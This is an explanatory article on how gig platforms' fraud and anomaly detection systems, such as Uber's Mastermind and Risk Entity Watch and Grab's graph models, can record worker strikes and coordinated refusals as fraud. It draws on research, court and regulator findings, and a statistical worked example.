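# When algorithmic management treats worker resistance as fraud or anomaly

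## What is algorithmic management, and what counts as worker resistance?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, score, pay, discipline or remove workers. It is most familiar from platforms, the companies that match workers with customers through an app or website and set the terms. Examples are Uber for rides, Deliveroo and Zomato for meals, and Upwork for online freelance work. Warehouses and other conventional employers use it too. Many of these companies also run software that looks for fraud and unusual behavior, and that software can flag workers who protest.

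On December 31, 2025, couriers across India stayed logged out of their apps from seven in the morning until midnight to demand assured wages, social security and labor protections. Unions said more than 200,000 took part, according to The News Minute's *Over two lakh gig workers log off nationwide* (a lakh is 100,000). In a courier's work history, a day like that appears as a gap, with the account offline and no orders sent to it. A fever, a broken motorcycle or a better offer from a rival app would leave the same gap.

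The people who run platforms can misread such gaps too. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 17 managers who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. One said that after a strike without notice, a company might think, "probably the competitor is paying a lot of money; everybody went there." Other managers in the study recognized strikes. So when a protester ends up with a lower score or a blocked account, the system may have been unable to distinguish dissent from misconduct, or its operator may have chosen not to.

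### The six functions

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research on software that manages people and sorted what it does, which they call "algorithmic control", into six functions. They built on the economist Richard Edwards's earlier argument that employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and found two functions under each heading. The software directs workers by restricting and recommending, evaluates them by recording and rating, and disciplines them by replacing and rewarding.

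| Function | What the employer does with the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Shows workers only some information and prevents some actions | Food-delivery platforms let couriers see only part of the available shifts and orders |
| Recommending | Prompts the choice the employer prefers | Uber used braking and acceleration data to suggest when a driver should rest |
| Recording | Collects detailed data on behavior, often in real time | Uber tracked each driver's share of canceled trips and unaccepted requests |
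| Rating | Turns reviews and other data into a measure of present or future performance | Care.com gave more prominence to carers with high ratings who answered 75 percent of messages within a day |
| Replacing | Removes workers quickly or automatically and brings in substitutes | Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who kept bidding for projects without winning any |
| Rewarding | Gives compliant workers more work, higher pay or more flexibility at once | Couriers for the delivery platform Caviar who followed its assignments got more of them |

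The output of one function becomes the input to another. When a worker refuses an offer, the system records the refusal and lowers the worker's rating, which then determines who gets work the next day. In one warehouse that Kellogg and colleagues describe, a handheld scanner measured lateness and time spent searching the wrong bin. Software used these measurements to compute a score and alerted a manager if it stayed low, so a person was still involved before any penalty. On ride-hailing platforms, a low passenger rating and a low acceptance rate could end a driver's access immediately.

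People still take part in algorithmic management. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India, who experienced the app as their manager but believed that human teams controlled its rules. Managers' accounts support that belief. One told Dasgupta and colleagues that policy staff and specialists in privacy and employment law met with developers and data scientists to decide how to tackle problem behavior. People also choose what the software records and how low a score may fall before a worker is penalized. Kellogg and colleagues add that employers who present their systems as fully automated may be deliberately playing down their own role, which leaves workers unsure where to direct a complaint.

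### Deactivation and contractor status

Deactivation is the temporary or permanent loss of access to the account through which a worker gets work. Indian couriers call it ID blocking. Outlook Business' *Will Food Delivery, Quick Commerce Orders Arrive on New Year's Eve?* reported that "arbitrary blocking of worker IDs" was among the grievances before the New Year's Eve strike. Williams and Rani, in *Resilience through resistance*, cite figures published by the International Labour Organization in 2021 showing that 19 percent of ride-hailing drivers and 15 percent of couriers had been deactivated. Those figures cover deactivation for any reason, deserved or not.

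For an employee, the nearest equivalent is suspension or dismissal, and in most countries the law requires some procedure for dismissal, such as a stated reason, a notice period or a tribunal that can hear a complaint. Platform workers are mostly independent contractors, self-employed people who sell a service under a commercial contract. Williams and Rani note that this status cuts them off from standard labor and social protections. The exclusion predates the apps, since conventional firms, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, built their grievance and disciplinary procedures for core full-time staff and often left out contract workers. Some platforms do have their own disciplinary steps, and one manager in the study described a notice, then a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one. Such steps let the courier know what is coming, but they don't by themselves provide anyone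 with whom the courier can contest the decision.

Employee status does not solve the problem. According to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026), hundreds of platform workers in Mexico stopped work for two hours on May 15, 2026, after they had won employee status. Their demands included an end to unjustified deactivations.

Contractor status also changes how a strike looks to the company. Woodcock observes in *The Fight Against Platform Capitalism* that self-employed workers have found they can strike without following the regulations that bind employees. Those regulations often require a union to give notice, which burdens strikers but also lets the employer know why people are absent. Contractors may walk out without notice, so they can easily call a sudden strike, but the company can also easily misread it or pretend to. They also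 usually lack the legal protection that lawful strikers have.

### From the open strike to the quiet workaround

Resistance here means anything workers do to change or escape the terms a company sets through its software. Kellogg and colleagues call it "algoactivism". It ranges from public strikes to tricks that one driver keeps private.

Open strikes are the easiest form of resistance to recognize. On October 22, 2026, fourteen unions joined a four-hour stoppage and protest in Athens, where delivery workers demanded fair pay, stronger protections and more transparency from platforms (To Vima, *Greek Food Delivery Workers Stage Four-Hour Strike*, 2026). Other strikes get little publicity. In Bangalore in 2018, food couriers told Woodcock that their pay had dropped from 60 rupees a delivery to 30. They also said that 300 to 400 workers had recently won local concessions through a wildcat strike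 (one called without formal procedure). Woodcock had seen nothing in the news about platform strikes there. In London, workers organized through WhatsApp groups, one of which had hundreds of members. In both cities, workers learned of pay changes only when the platform announced them, and because they had no channel for negotiation, complaints quickly led to strikes.

Even a large, well-publicized strike can be hard to see in delivery totals. *Gig Workers Accuse Delivery Platforms Of Profiting From New Year Rush*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the Indian unions counted more than 200,000 people logged out, while Eternal, which runs Zomato and the grocery service Blinkit, said it had delivered at a record pace that night. Both claims can be true because the unions were counting people and Eternal was counting deliveries. According to NDTV, one platform was also advertising up to 2,000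 rupees for the six hours before midnight, which it called standard practice at peak times. Couriers who accepted such offers could have covered for those who stayed away.

A second kind of resistance uses the app's own rules and works best when many workers do it together. For example, couriers who know that the app may offer a refused order again for more pay can all refuse it. They stay logged in and don't lie, but their acceptance rates fall at the same time. Managers tend to call this gaming, which means using a system's rules in a way its designers did not intend, with or without deception.

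Workers also use workarounds, which are unofficial ways to get around a rule or defect of the app. Kellogg and colleagues report that some Uber drivers switched off driver mode in certain neighborhoods, waited in residential streets to avoid bar customers, or logged off often to avoid long trips. Freelancers with bad ratings started again under new accounts. Williams and Rani found that platform workers often turn to informal acts like these because formal ones face high barriers.

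Most forms of worker resistance predate algorithmic management. More than a century ago, Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, complained of "soldiering", workers' practice of deliberately holding down their pace. In a work-to-rule, employees follow every regulation to the letter, which slows the job drastically. The political scientist James C. Scott, writing about Malaysian rice farmers in the 1980s, described foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and petty theft as everyday forms of resistance, chosen by people for whom open conflict was too risky. Such tactics worked partly because nobody could measure them. A foreman might suspect that a three-hour job needed only two, but could seldom prove it. Couriers can still drag their feet, but their phones record how long they take, and someone has to decide what a slow hour in the data means.

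The same act can also be both resistance and fraud. Strictly, fraud is deception for gain, though platform contracts often use the word more broadly. A courier who fakes a GPS position to get orders without waiting outside a restaurant may be resisting a bad rule, but is also deceiving the company to get paid. A courier who marks a meal as delivered and eats it has committed fraud, whatever the grievance behind it. Dasgupta and colleagues count all of these as algoactivism, alongside strikes. That suits a study of how managers react, but it means some of the penalties they list may have been for fraud in the strict sense.

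### Three routes from resistance to misconduct

A worker's act of resistance can be recorded as misconduct because a detector flags it, because it lowers a score that doesn't record reasons, or because a manager or a written rule classifies it as misconduct.

A detector is a program that searches records for signs of fraud or for anomalies, which are records that differ from most others or from the same person's past records. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues about a rule that blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as the system detected signs of anomalous transactions. If those signs came from a protest without deception, the block was based on a false positive, a case the detector flags even though the misconduct it is meant to find did not occur.

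Scores work differently because they can penalize workers whom nobody suspects of anything. A reliability score adds up attendance, cancellations or accepted offers, so a striker's absence lowers it. Kellogg and colleagues report that Upwork hid the profiles of freelancers who had not worked for 30 days. Illness, a holiday and a month-long boycott would all have had the same result. In 2020, an Italian court ruled against Deliveroo in a case about a score of this general type. The problem with such scores is that they record absences correctly but their designers left out the reasons for them.

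A person decides how to classify workers' acts, either directly or by writing a rule in advance. The managers in the Dasgupta study sorted couriers' acts into gaming, fraud and industrial protest, and their choice affected what the company did next. Eternal's founder, Deepinder Goyal, used a similar label in public after the New Year's Eve strike, when he said that support from local law enforcers had kept a "small number of miscreants in check". The remark did not block anyone's account, but Goyal knew that a strike was on, so confusion in the data cannot explain the label.

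The excuse that "the system could not tell" is most plausible when a detector flags a strike that nobody announced. It is weaker for a score, because the company could have asked workers for their reasons but built a formula without them. It does not excuse a manager who knows of the protest and calls it fraud anyway. In practice, these routes also combine, as when a detector raises a flag and a manager then picks the clause that fits it.

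Retaliation is a rival explanation in every case. It means punishing a worker for protesting or organizing, whatever reason the company gives, and "our system detected irregular activity" is a convenient reason. In April 2025, Blinkit couriers in Varanasi said the company had blocked their IDs in retaliation for a protest over wages and forced hours, according to *India*, a Deccan Herald report (Choudhary, 2025). They may well have been right, but we would expect a block after a protest under all four explanations, so the timing alone doesn't show which applies. The categories can also overlap. If a contract forbids coordinated refusals and a manager enforces that clause, the classification is itself punishment for protest, and the dispute is over whether the clause is lawful.

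### What evidence would tell them apart

The best evidence of whether a company is penalizing protest comes from comparing workers who have the same record but played different parts in the protest. Suppose two couriers were both offline from seven until midnight, one a union spokesperson who was protesting and the other a guest at a wedding. If both lose the same number of points, a score that ignores why they were offline is enough to explain the penalty. If only the spokesperson loses the account, that score can't explain the different treatment, and the company needs to show some other relevant difference between the two couriers.

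To show that a detector was responsible, a company would need the original alert, timestamped before any human decision, and the rule or threshold that triggered it. The detector should also have flagged the same pattern outside protests. If a manager made the classification in good faith, there should be a case note, a clause that predates the protest, and some history of enforcing that clause against others. Retaliation is more likely if the worker crossed no threshold, the stated reason changes on appeal, or internal messages single out the organizers.

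A platform can apply the same rule to everyone and still be targeting a strike. If it hears that a strike is planned, it can double the penalty for absence the week before, which will also penalize a courier who takes the day off for a wedding. When and why the platform adopted the rule therefore matters as much as whom it penalized. Deactivation is also common enough that some participants in any large strike would have lost their accounts that month anyway. Comparing the strikers' deactivation rate with that of similar couriers who worked, or with their own rate in a normal month, helps show whether striking made a difference.

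Perhaps the best evidence of whether a company penalized a strike deliberately or by mistake is how it responds once it learns that the flagged log-off was a strike. If it promptly restores the workers' accounts, it can plausibly say it made a mistake, but if it leaves the penalty in place, it has chosen to penalize the strike, even if the penalty was first imposed automatically.

Nearly all of this evidence is on the company's servers. A blocked courier usually has only the message in the app, some screenshots and the date of the protest. After a strike like the one in Bangalore, there may be no newspaper report to confirm the date.

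## How do platforms detect fraud and anomalies?

Most of what outsiders know about platforms' fraud detection software comes from the engineers who build it. Uber has publicly described parts of its system since 2017, and Grab, which offers rides, deliveries and payments in Southeast Asia, has published similar descriptions. Both companies write mainly about payment and promotion fraud, where the first suspects are usually customers. They mention drivers and couriers as possible accomplices, or as one of several kinds of account that the same software scores.

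Platforms do face real fraud. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (Hewageegana, Harischandra and colleagues, 2024) describes drivers who fake their GPS position to seem closer to passengers, take needlessly long routes, or log trips that never happened with an accomplice as the passenger. Others reach the pickup point and offer the passenger a lower price to take the trip outside the app. Companies combine several methods to detect such behavior, and each method makes its own assumption about what is normal.

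### Hand-written rules

The simplest detector is a rule written by an analyst. Diao and Geracioti's *Mastermind* (2017) describes the engine Uber built to run such rules. The engine checks for fraud at "checkpoints", events such as a signup, a login or a ride request. Each rule has a property, predicates and actions. The property sets the cities where the rule is active and any constants it needs there, such as a threshold of ten. The predicates are conditions that must all hold before the rule fires. The actions range from extra validation to a rejected request or a ban. For example, an analyst might write a rule that rejects a trip request if the account is less than a day old and has made more than ten requests in the past hour.

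When a request arrives, Uber's Mastermind system first collects relevant features, which are measured quantities such as the number of requests in the last hour. It sends these to machine learning models, which return risk scores, and then applies rules to both the features and the scores. People at Uber write the rules that determine what a given score leads to.

Rules are based on their authors' ideas of normal behavior, which go out of date. Diao and Geracioti call this their biggest problem. Most rules work for several weeks, then fraudsters adapt and false positives rise. Missing data can also cause false positives. In the programming language Uber started from, an empty value counted as less than one, so a rule that banned users with a value below one would also have banned anyone whose data had failed to load. Uber's engineers disallowed the comparison.

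Two other features of Mastermind matter for protests. Analysts can run a new rule in a trial mode that records whom the rule would have applied to, without applying it. They can also set a rule's status city by city, and in 2017 a change took about a minute to take effect. If the engine still works this way, a company that knows its couriers in one city are on strike can easily suspend a rule there for the day.

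### Models trained on past fraud

Rules cannot cover every combination of circumstances, so companies also train supervised models. Engineers give the model many past cases, each labeled as fraud or not, and the model finds the combinations of features that best predict the label. It gives each new case a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the case is to be fraud. Many companies use gradient-boosted trees for this. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

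A common label for fraud is the chargeback, a refund that a bank makes when a customer disputes a card payment. Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) also counts completed trips or orders for which Uber could not collect the money. Both labels have the advantage of not depending on a manager's opinion of a worker, and a courier who stays offline for a day produces no payments to dispute. The risk of treating resistance as fraud is greater when the label is an earlier decision to block someone, because a model trained on such decisions will repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

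Supervised models assume that future fraud will resemble past fraud and that cases without a fraud label are honest, but neither assumption is quite true. Uber says these models are great at catching past patterns but can't stop new ones. Labels also arrive late, because customers may dispute a payment weeks after the trip. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two people who work on fraud at Grab, puts the delay at weeks to months and adds that investigators have time to confirm only some of the cases. Fraud is also rare, so a model could be right nearly every time by labelling everyone honest. Hewageegana and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to give errors on fraud cases more weight during training. This helps the model catch more fraud, but it typically also produces more false positives.

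Uber built RADAR to respond faster to new attacks. It forecasts payment activity and losses hour by hour from their recent trend and seasonal pattern, and treats a large departure from the forecast as an anomaly. If the projected loss is severe, RADAR opens a task for an analyst. A second component searches the fraudulent orders for combinations of characteristics that often occur together, turns these into candidate rules, and discards those that would flag too many legitimate trips. Analysts review the remaining rules before Mastermind runs them, but this review does not cover the case of each person a rule later catches. Uber warns that a small mistake at this stage could lead to wrong action against thousands of users.

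### Finding the unusual without labels

Unsupervised detection searches for anomalies without using labels. *Risk Entity Watch* (Settles, Zelvenskiy and Noru, 2023) describes Uber's unsupervised system of the same name. An entity is anything that takes part in an event, such as a driver, rider, payment method, phone or email address. For each entity, the system computes metrics such as the number of completed trips over several time windows, for example six hours, seven days and 30 days.

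With $a$ time windows, $e$ entities and $m$ metrics, one type of event yields $a \times e \times m$ features. For example, four windows, ten entities and 25 metrics would yield 1,000. Uber had more than 50 types of event, so it could generate far more features than any one model needs. Engineers choose among the features.

This choice largely determines what the system flags. People use the app in very different ways, and one rider's yearly mileage can be a thousand times another's without any fraud. The engineers therefore adjust each entity's figures for time before they compare entities. Even then, Settles and colleagues concede, many records look anomalous but don't matter to the business, and the engineers keep adjusting the features until the anomalies are "business-relevant". People still decide which kinds of unusual behavior to flag, even though an unsupervised detector doesn't need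 them to label fraud in advance.

#### A worked example: the isolation forest

Uber says that Risk Entity Watch offers detectors "ranging from tree-based to neural net-based algorithms" but does not name them. The best-known tree-based detector is the isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in *Isolation Forest* in 2008. It illustrates how tree-based detection works, though Uber may not use it.

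The method measures how easily random cuts separate one record from the others. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on a variant, describes the steps. The program builds many trees, each from a new random sample of accounts. For each tree, it picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest in the sample, then splits the accounts at that value. It splits each group again in the same way until every account is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

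Suppose one courier canceled 60 orders last week and nobody else in the sample canceled more than ten. If the program happens to pick cancellations as the feature, it will cut the sample at a random value between zero and 60. Five times out of six, that value will be above ten, and the single cut will isolate the courier. Isolating a courier with five cancellations, in the middle of the group, will usually take many cuts.

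The number of cuts it takes to isolate account $x$ in one tree is its path length, $h(x)$. The program averages this over all trees and converts it into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-\frac{E[h(x)]}{c(n)}}$$

Here $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length, $n$ is the sample size, and $c(n)$ is the typical path length for a sample of that size, taken from the theory of search trees. For 256 accounts, a common choice, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. An account that takes four cuts on average to isolate scores 0.76, one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021), which tested the method on hives, interprets scores near 1 as anomalies and scores of about 0.5 or less as normal data. The formula has no term for fraud, so it applies equally to courier accounts and hive data.

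The score doesn't show how far or in which direction an account deviates from the norm, which *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* (2020) lists as a drawback of the method. A courier who works far more than everyone else and one who works far less could get the same score.

The method also assumes, as Liu wrote in *Anomaly detection using isolation* (2017), that anomalies are few and different from the rest. A lone courier who refuses every order fits that description. If a third of the city's couriers refuse every order, it takes more random cuts to separate any one of them from the others. Wikipedia's *Isolation forest* mentions a 2010 extension for anomalies that come in clusters, which a company could use to find such groups.

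#### How Uber explains a flag

A score alone would not help the agent who has to review it, so Uber developed Histogram Analysis of Important Features for Anomalies (HAIFA). For each feature, HAIFA sorts all accounts into narrow ranges of values and counts how many fall into each. If very few accounts share the flagged account's range for a feature, HAIFA reports that feature as a reason for the flag.

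On a platform with 10,000 couriers, a threshold of 0.1 percent of accounts is ten couriers. If the flagged courier shares a bucket for cancellations with three others and a bucket for hours online with 1,200, HAIFA lists cancellations as a reason and leaves out hours, because only the cancellations bucket is below the threshold.

The engineers first set this threshold by hand, but some anomalies came out with no reason. The program now searches for the lowest threshold that gives every anomaly at least one. The agent therefore always has something to look at, but the reason may be weak. If an account's values were each fairly ordinary and only odd in combination, the threshold would have to rise until one of them counted as rare. The only reason HAIFA ever gives is that a value is rare, so the agent learns that the courier canceled far more orders than others did but has to find out why from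 another source.

### Graphs: judging accounts by their connections

Organized fraudsters can spread their activity over many accounts, none of which looks odd alone. To find them, companies build graphs in which each account is a node and a line, called an edge, joins two accounts that share something, such as a phone or a transaction. Grab explains that fraudsters tend to share devices, Wi-Fi routers and addresses to keep costs down, so their accounts are densely connected.

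Molino, Yang and Hu (2021), in *Fraud Detection*, tested a graph model on drivers and riders at Uber. They used a relational graph convolutional network, which describes each user by a list of numbers and updates that list in rounds, called layers, by mixing in the numbers of connected users. The update rule is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{r}\sum_{j \in N_i^r} \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} W_r^{(l)} h_j^{(l)} + W_0^{(l)} h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

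where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list for user $i$ at layer $l$, and $N_i^r$ is the set of users joined to $i$ by a connection of type $r$. The weights $W_r$, which the model learns in training, determine how much each type of connection matters, and $W_0$ does the same for the user's own numbers. Dividing by $c_{i,r}$ keeps users with many connections from swamping the sum, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. After one layer a user's numbers reflect their direct connections, and after two they also reflect the connections of those connections. A final step turns the result into a fraud score.

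The engineers trained the network on four months of data to identify users who had a chargeback in a given period. They tested it on the following six weeks, whose outcomes were not in the training data. The network produced two scores per user, one as driver and one as rider. When the engineers added these scores to the features of Uber's existing model, its precision, the share of flagged users who had a chargeback, improved by 15 percent with a minimal increase in false positives. The two scores ranked fourth and 39th in importance among 200 features.

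The number of users wrongly flagged before or after the change is unknown because Molino and colleagues don't give the precision they started from. They also state that Uber did not use the model in production. The experiment shows that connections help predict chargebacks, but not that Uber has ever penalized anyone based on this model.

Grab trained the same kind of network on a graph with millions of nodes, of which only a few percent had labels. It reports a near-perfect fit to its labeled passengers, which is weaker evidence than Uber's test on later data. Grab also acknowledges that two users with the same internet address may be unrelated, since a mobile network can give one address to many phones. Graph models of this kind assume that connected people resemble each other, so an honest user can get a worse score because of someone else's behavior.

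Grab also has a graph model that needs no labels, called GraphBEAN. It learns to compress and then rebuild a graph of customers, merchants and orders. Rare behavior is harder to rebuild than common behavior, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. A second program tags some of the anomalies with a likely type of fraud, such as promotion abuse. Experts handle part of the output, and an automatic system handles the rest by withholding promotions or stopping transactions.

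#### Dense groups

A different approach searches the graph for a group with suspiciously many dealings among its members. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spade*, a joint project of Grab and the National University of Singapore, define the density of a group $S$ as

$$g(S) = \frac{f(S)}{|S|}$$

where $f(S)$ adds up the suspiciousness of the accounts in the group and of the transactions between them, and $|S|$ is the number of accounts. Suppose four fake customers each buy once from three colluding merchants, and every transaction counts as one. That makes 12 transactions among seven accounts, a density of 1.71. Add an honest customer who bought once from one of the merchants, and the density falls to 13 divided by eight, or 1.63.

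Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program "peels" the graph. It starts with all accounts, repeatedly removes the one that contributes least, and records the densest group it finds. That group is always at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. An earlier method, Fraudar, took 28 seconds on a graph with 6 million accounts and 25 million transactions. Spade recalculates only the part that a new transaction affects, which takes well under a thousandth of a second. Jiang and colleagues write that once Grab has identified the fraudsters, moderators ban or freeze their accounts.

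The method searches a graph of trades for the densest group, on the assumption that honest trade is spread thinly. But every graph has a densest part, so the search returns a group even on a day when nobody commits fraud. That group could include an office that orders lunch from the same three restaurants. Whether the group is treated as fraudulent depends on how much density the company tolerates, or on what the moderators find.

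#### Weak signals that pile up

The newest detailed account from either company is He and Loh's paper of May 2026, which describes a system Grab has used live since December 19, 2025. In the second half of 2025, fraudsters in one market registered thousands of fake passenger accounts and used promotion codes to take free or nearly free trips with colluding drivers. Honest passengers often use promotion codes too, so using one is weak evidence of fraud. If Grab had blocked everyone who used one, only about 16 percent of those blocked would have been confirmed fraudsters.

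He and Loh therefore count how often the signal occurs among each driver's trips. If $s$ of a driver's $t$ trips show the signal, and its share among all trips is $p$, they first pull the driver's share toward the average:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{s + Mp}{t + M}$$

where $M$ is the average number of trips per driver. They then measure how far the driver is from the average, relative to what chance would produce:

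$$z = \frac{\tilde{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}}$$

If 10 percent of all trips use a promotion and drivers average 50 trips, a driver with 60 promotional trips out of 100 gets a $z$ of about 11. A driver with two out of two gets only 0.16, because two trips are little evidence.

On one day at the height of the fraud, a threshold of 40 flagged 59 drivers and, through them, 3,196 passengers. Grab's reviewers had confirmed 2,994 of those passengers, or 93.7 percent, as fraudsters. This is a large improvement on 16 percent, but about 200 of the flagged passengers had not been confirmed. He and Loh publish no equivalent figure for drivers, although the alerts are about drivers and could lead to them losing their income.

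The formula assumes that trips are independent, so promotional passengers should be spread fairly evenly among drivers. As He and Loh acknowledge, real trips are not independent. A driver who waits outside a shopping center during a promotion will get a high score without committing fraud. The researchers chose a cutoff of 40 because scores in quiet periods never went above about 30. This sensible precaution protects people only against the kinds of coincidence that occurred in those periods.

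A second case in the paper shows how hard it is to measure errors. Only 17 percent of the accounts flagged in a credit card fraud case were on the police list used to identify guilty accounts. He and Loh suspected that the list was incomplete, drew 20 of the 385 unlisted accounts at random, and found that all 20 had been deactivated about 15 months later. From this they estimate a true precision of at least 87 percent. The case notes did point to payment fraud, but this estimate relies on Grab's own enforcement decisions instead of the police list.

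### Lockstep detection

Platforms can also use lockstep detection, which looks for groups of accounts that do the same things at about the same times, on the assumption that people who act independently rarely do. The method comes from social networks, where someone who controls thousands of fake accounts may have them all "like" the same pages within a few hours. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review of this research, describes two systems. CopyCatch finds tightly synchronized groups but misses those whose actions only partly overlap. SynchroTrap compares accounts by how many of their time-stamped actions match and clusters the similar ones, so it also catches loose coordination. In one month of use it uncovered 1,156 large campaigns and more than two million malicious accounts, though not in real time.

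Later methods need even less overlap. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) added an artificial fraud group to Amazon data. Its method, FraudTrap, scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of fraud caught, even when the group's members shared few targets. However, accuracy is easier to measure with an artificial group than with a real one, because the researchers know exactly who belongs to it.

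The assumption that people act independently fits page likes better than delivery work. Couriers log in at the same time before lunch, log off at the same time in a storm, and turn down the same badly paid order. A platform that applied lockstep detection to its workers would have to allow for these shared causes, including strikes. He and Loh discuss CopyCatch as related research, but neither they nor the Uber engineers describe using lockstep detection on workers' log-ins or refusals. It is unknown whether any platform does this.

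### What Uber says about human review

Uber's descriptions of human review differ by system. In 2017, Diao and Geracioti wrote that Uber planned to send cases to a person when confidence in a rule was low, which implies that Mastermind could act without human review at the time. In RADAR, analysts approve rules. For Risk Entity Watch, Settles and colleagues say that agents review each flagged entity and decide whether there is enough evidence to act. But elsewhere in the article, they say that anomalies are "typically" sent for manual review first, which leaves room for exceptions.

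The company's documents for workers are less specific. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) says that Uber uses automated and manual systems to detect fraud, "including reviews by fraud specialists", but does not promise that a specialist sees every case. Uber's privacy notice for drivers and couriers (2026) promises manual review when software flags a document or photo. It also describes tools that look for behaviors "which vary significantly from typical user behavior" and says Uber may limit a person's access if it detects potential fraud, but it does not mention a reviewer there. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation published by Minnesota's labor department, says the company may suspend drivers for fraud and inform them afterward.

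Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found Uber had deactivated drivers automatically without adequate human review from 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal the decision. This period ended before Uber published its account of Risk Entity Watch, so the finding does not show how Uber handles that system's flags.

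Grab is clearer about its newest system. He and Loh say that the alerts only set priorities for investigation, that an analyst reviews a case before Grab blocks anyone, and that users can appeal.

### What remains unknown about current systems

Uber's current Colorado policy lets couriers decline any offer, but treats it as fraud if they accept deliveries without intending to complete them and cancel "an unusually high number." It also treats as fraud a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than GPS estimates and other couriers' times in the same city would suggest. Both tests compare a courier with some expected level, but the policy does not say how many cancellations are unusually high or how much longer is too long. The first test also depends on intent, which a count of cancellations cannot show.

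Uber's 2026 privacy notice lists trip and delivery data among the information the company uses to detect fraud, and it defines that data to include acceptance and cancellation rates. Coordinated refusals affect these rates and may therefore influence fraud detection, but the notice doesn't specify which models use the rates, if any, or how much they count.

Outsiders also don't know whether Risk Entity Watch still runs in the form its engineers described in 2023, how many of its flags concern workers, or how often the agents reject them. Research papers don't reliably show what a company uses. Grab, for example, says it intends to adopt some of the models from its work with the National University of Singapore "once the research matures".

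Platforms may next add language models to their fraud detection. *SR-Fraud* (2026) proposes that rules and tree-based models screen all payments and pass the risky or ambiguous ones to a language-model agent, which assigns each payment one of five risk levels. The proposal covers payments in general, not gig work. Uber's notice mentions generative AI only for customer support, but customer support is also where Uber sends workers with questions about fraud detection.

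Companies often keep detection rules secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. He and Loh argue that Grab could publish its rules in full, because anyone who wanted to avoid detection would have to recruit many more drivers or merchants to collect the money, which would use up the profit. Their argument means that not every fraud detector has to be secret to work, but it doesn't apply to a cancellation threshold, which a courier could avoid by stopping one cancellation short.

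## Why can a protest look like fraud in the data?

Fraud detectors work from records of what an account did, such as hours online, cancellations and shared phones. When a protest and a fraud leave the same record, no detector can tell them apart from that record alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why.

### When two causes leave the same record

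Let $x$ be a courier's record for one day, and suppose the courier is either a fraudster ($F$) or an honest worker on strike ($S$). Bayes' rule gives the odds of fraud after someone has looked at the record:

$$\frac{P(F \mid x)}{P(S \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid F)}{P(x \mid S)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(S)}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before seeing the record, that a worker is a fraudster rather than a striker. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how often fraudsters leave such a record with how often strikers do. In a city with 100 fraudsters and 500 strikers, the starting odds are one to five. If fraudsters are three times as likely as strikers to leave this record, the odds rise to three to five. If both groups are equally likely to leave it, the ratio is one and the odds stay at one to five.

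Moving the threshold doesn't help if the ratio is one for every possible record. A strict threshold might flag 10 percent of the fraudsters and 10 percent of the strikers, and a loose one 80 percent of each, but in both cases strikers make up five out of every six people flagged. Statisticians would say that the cause is not identifiable from these data, meaning that no one could determine it even with an unlimited amount of the same kind of data.

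Other information, such as a disputed payment, a GPS trace or a union's strike call, could change the ratio. The excuse that "the system could not tell" therefore applies only to the data that engineers gave the detector. The company may hold other data that would have settled the matter. It can also compare work histories across all its couriers. One gap means little, but 500 gaps that begin in the same minute point to a common cause, even if they don't show what it was.

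Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, wrote that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish that a fraud took place, and that a high fraud score is a reason to investigate. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019), in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, similarly distinguish anomalies from malicious events. They quote the statistician Douglas Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation different enough "to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism." By that definition, a detector is correct to flag a striker, because a strike is a different mechanism from an ordinary working day, but it is a mistake to take the flag as a sign of fraud.

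### What a flag means during a protest

An invented example shows how much a protest can change what a flag means. A platform has 10,000 couriers, including 100 fraudsters. Its detector flags 90 percent of the fraudsters and 1 percent of the honest couriers. One day 500 honest couriers protest, and their behavior is unusual enough that the detector flags 60 percent of them.

| Group | Share flagged | Flags on an ordinary day | Flags on the day of the protest |
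|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 90% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest couriers who don't protest | 1% | 99 of 9,900 | 94 of 9,400 |
| Honest couriers who protest | 60% | – | 300 of 500 |
| All flags | | 189 | 484 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 48% | 19% |

Even on the ordinary day, more than half the flags are wrong, because there are so many honest couriers that the 1 percent flagged by mistake outnumber the fraudsters caught. The same problem arises generally in detecting rare events. Bolton and Hand describe a detector that classifies 99 percent of both honest and fraudulent records correctly. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about nine of every 100 flags are correct.

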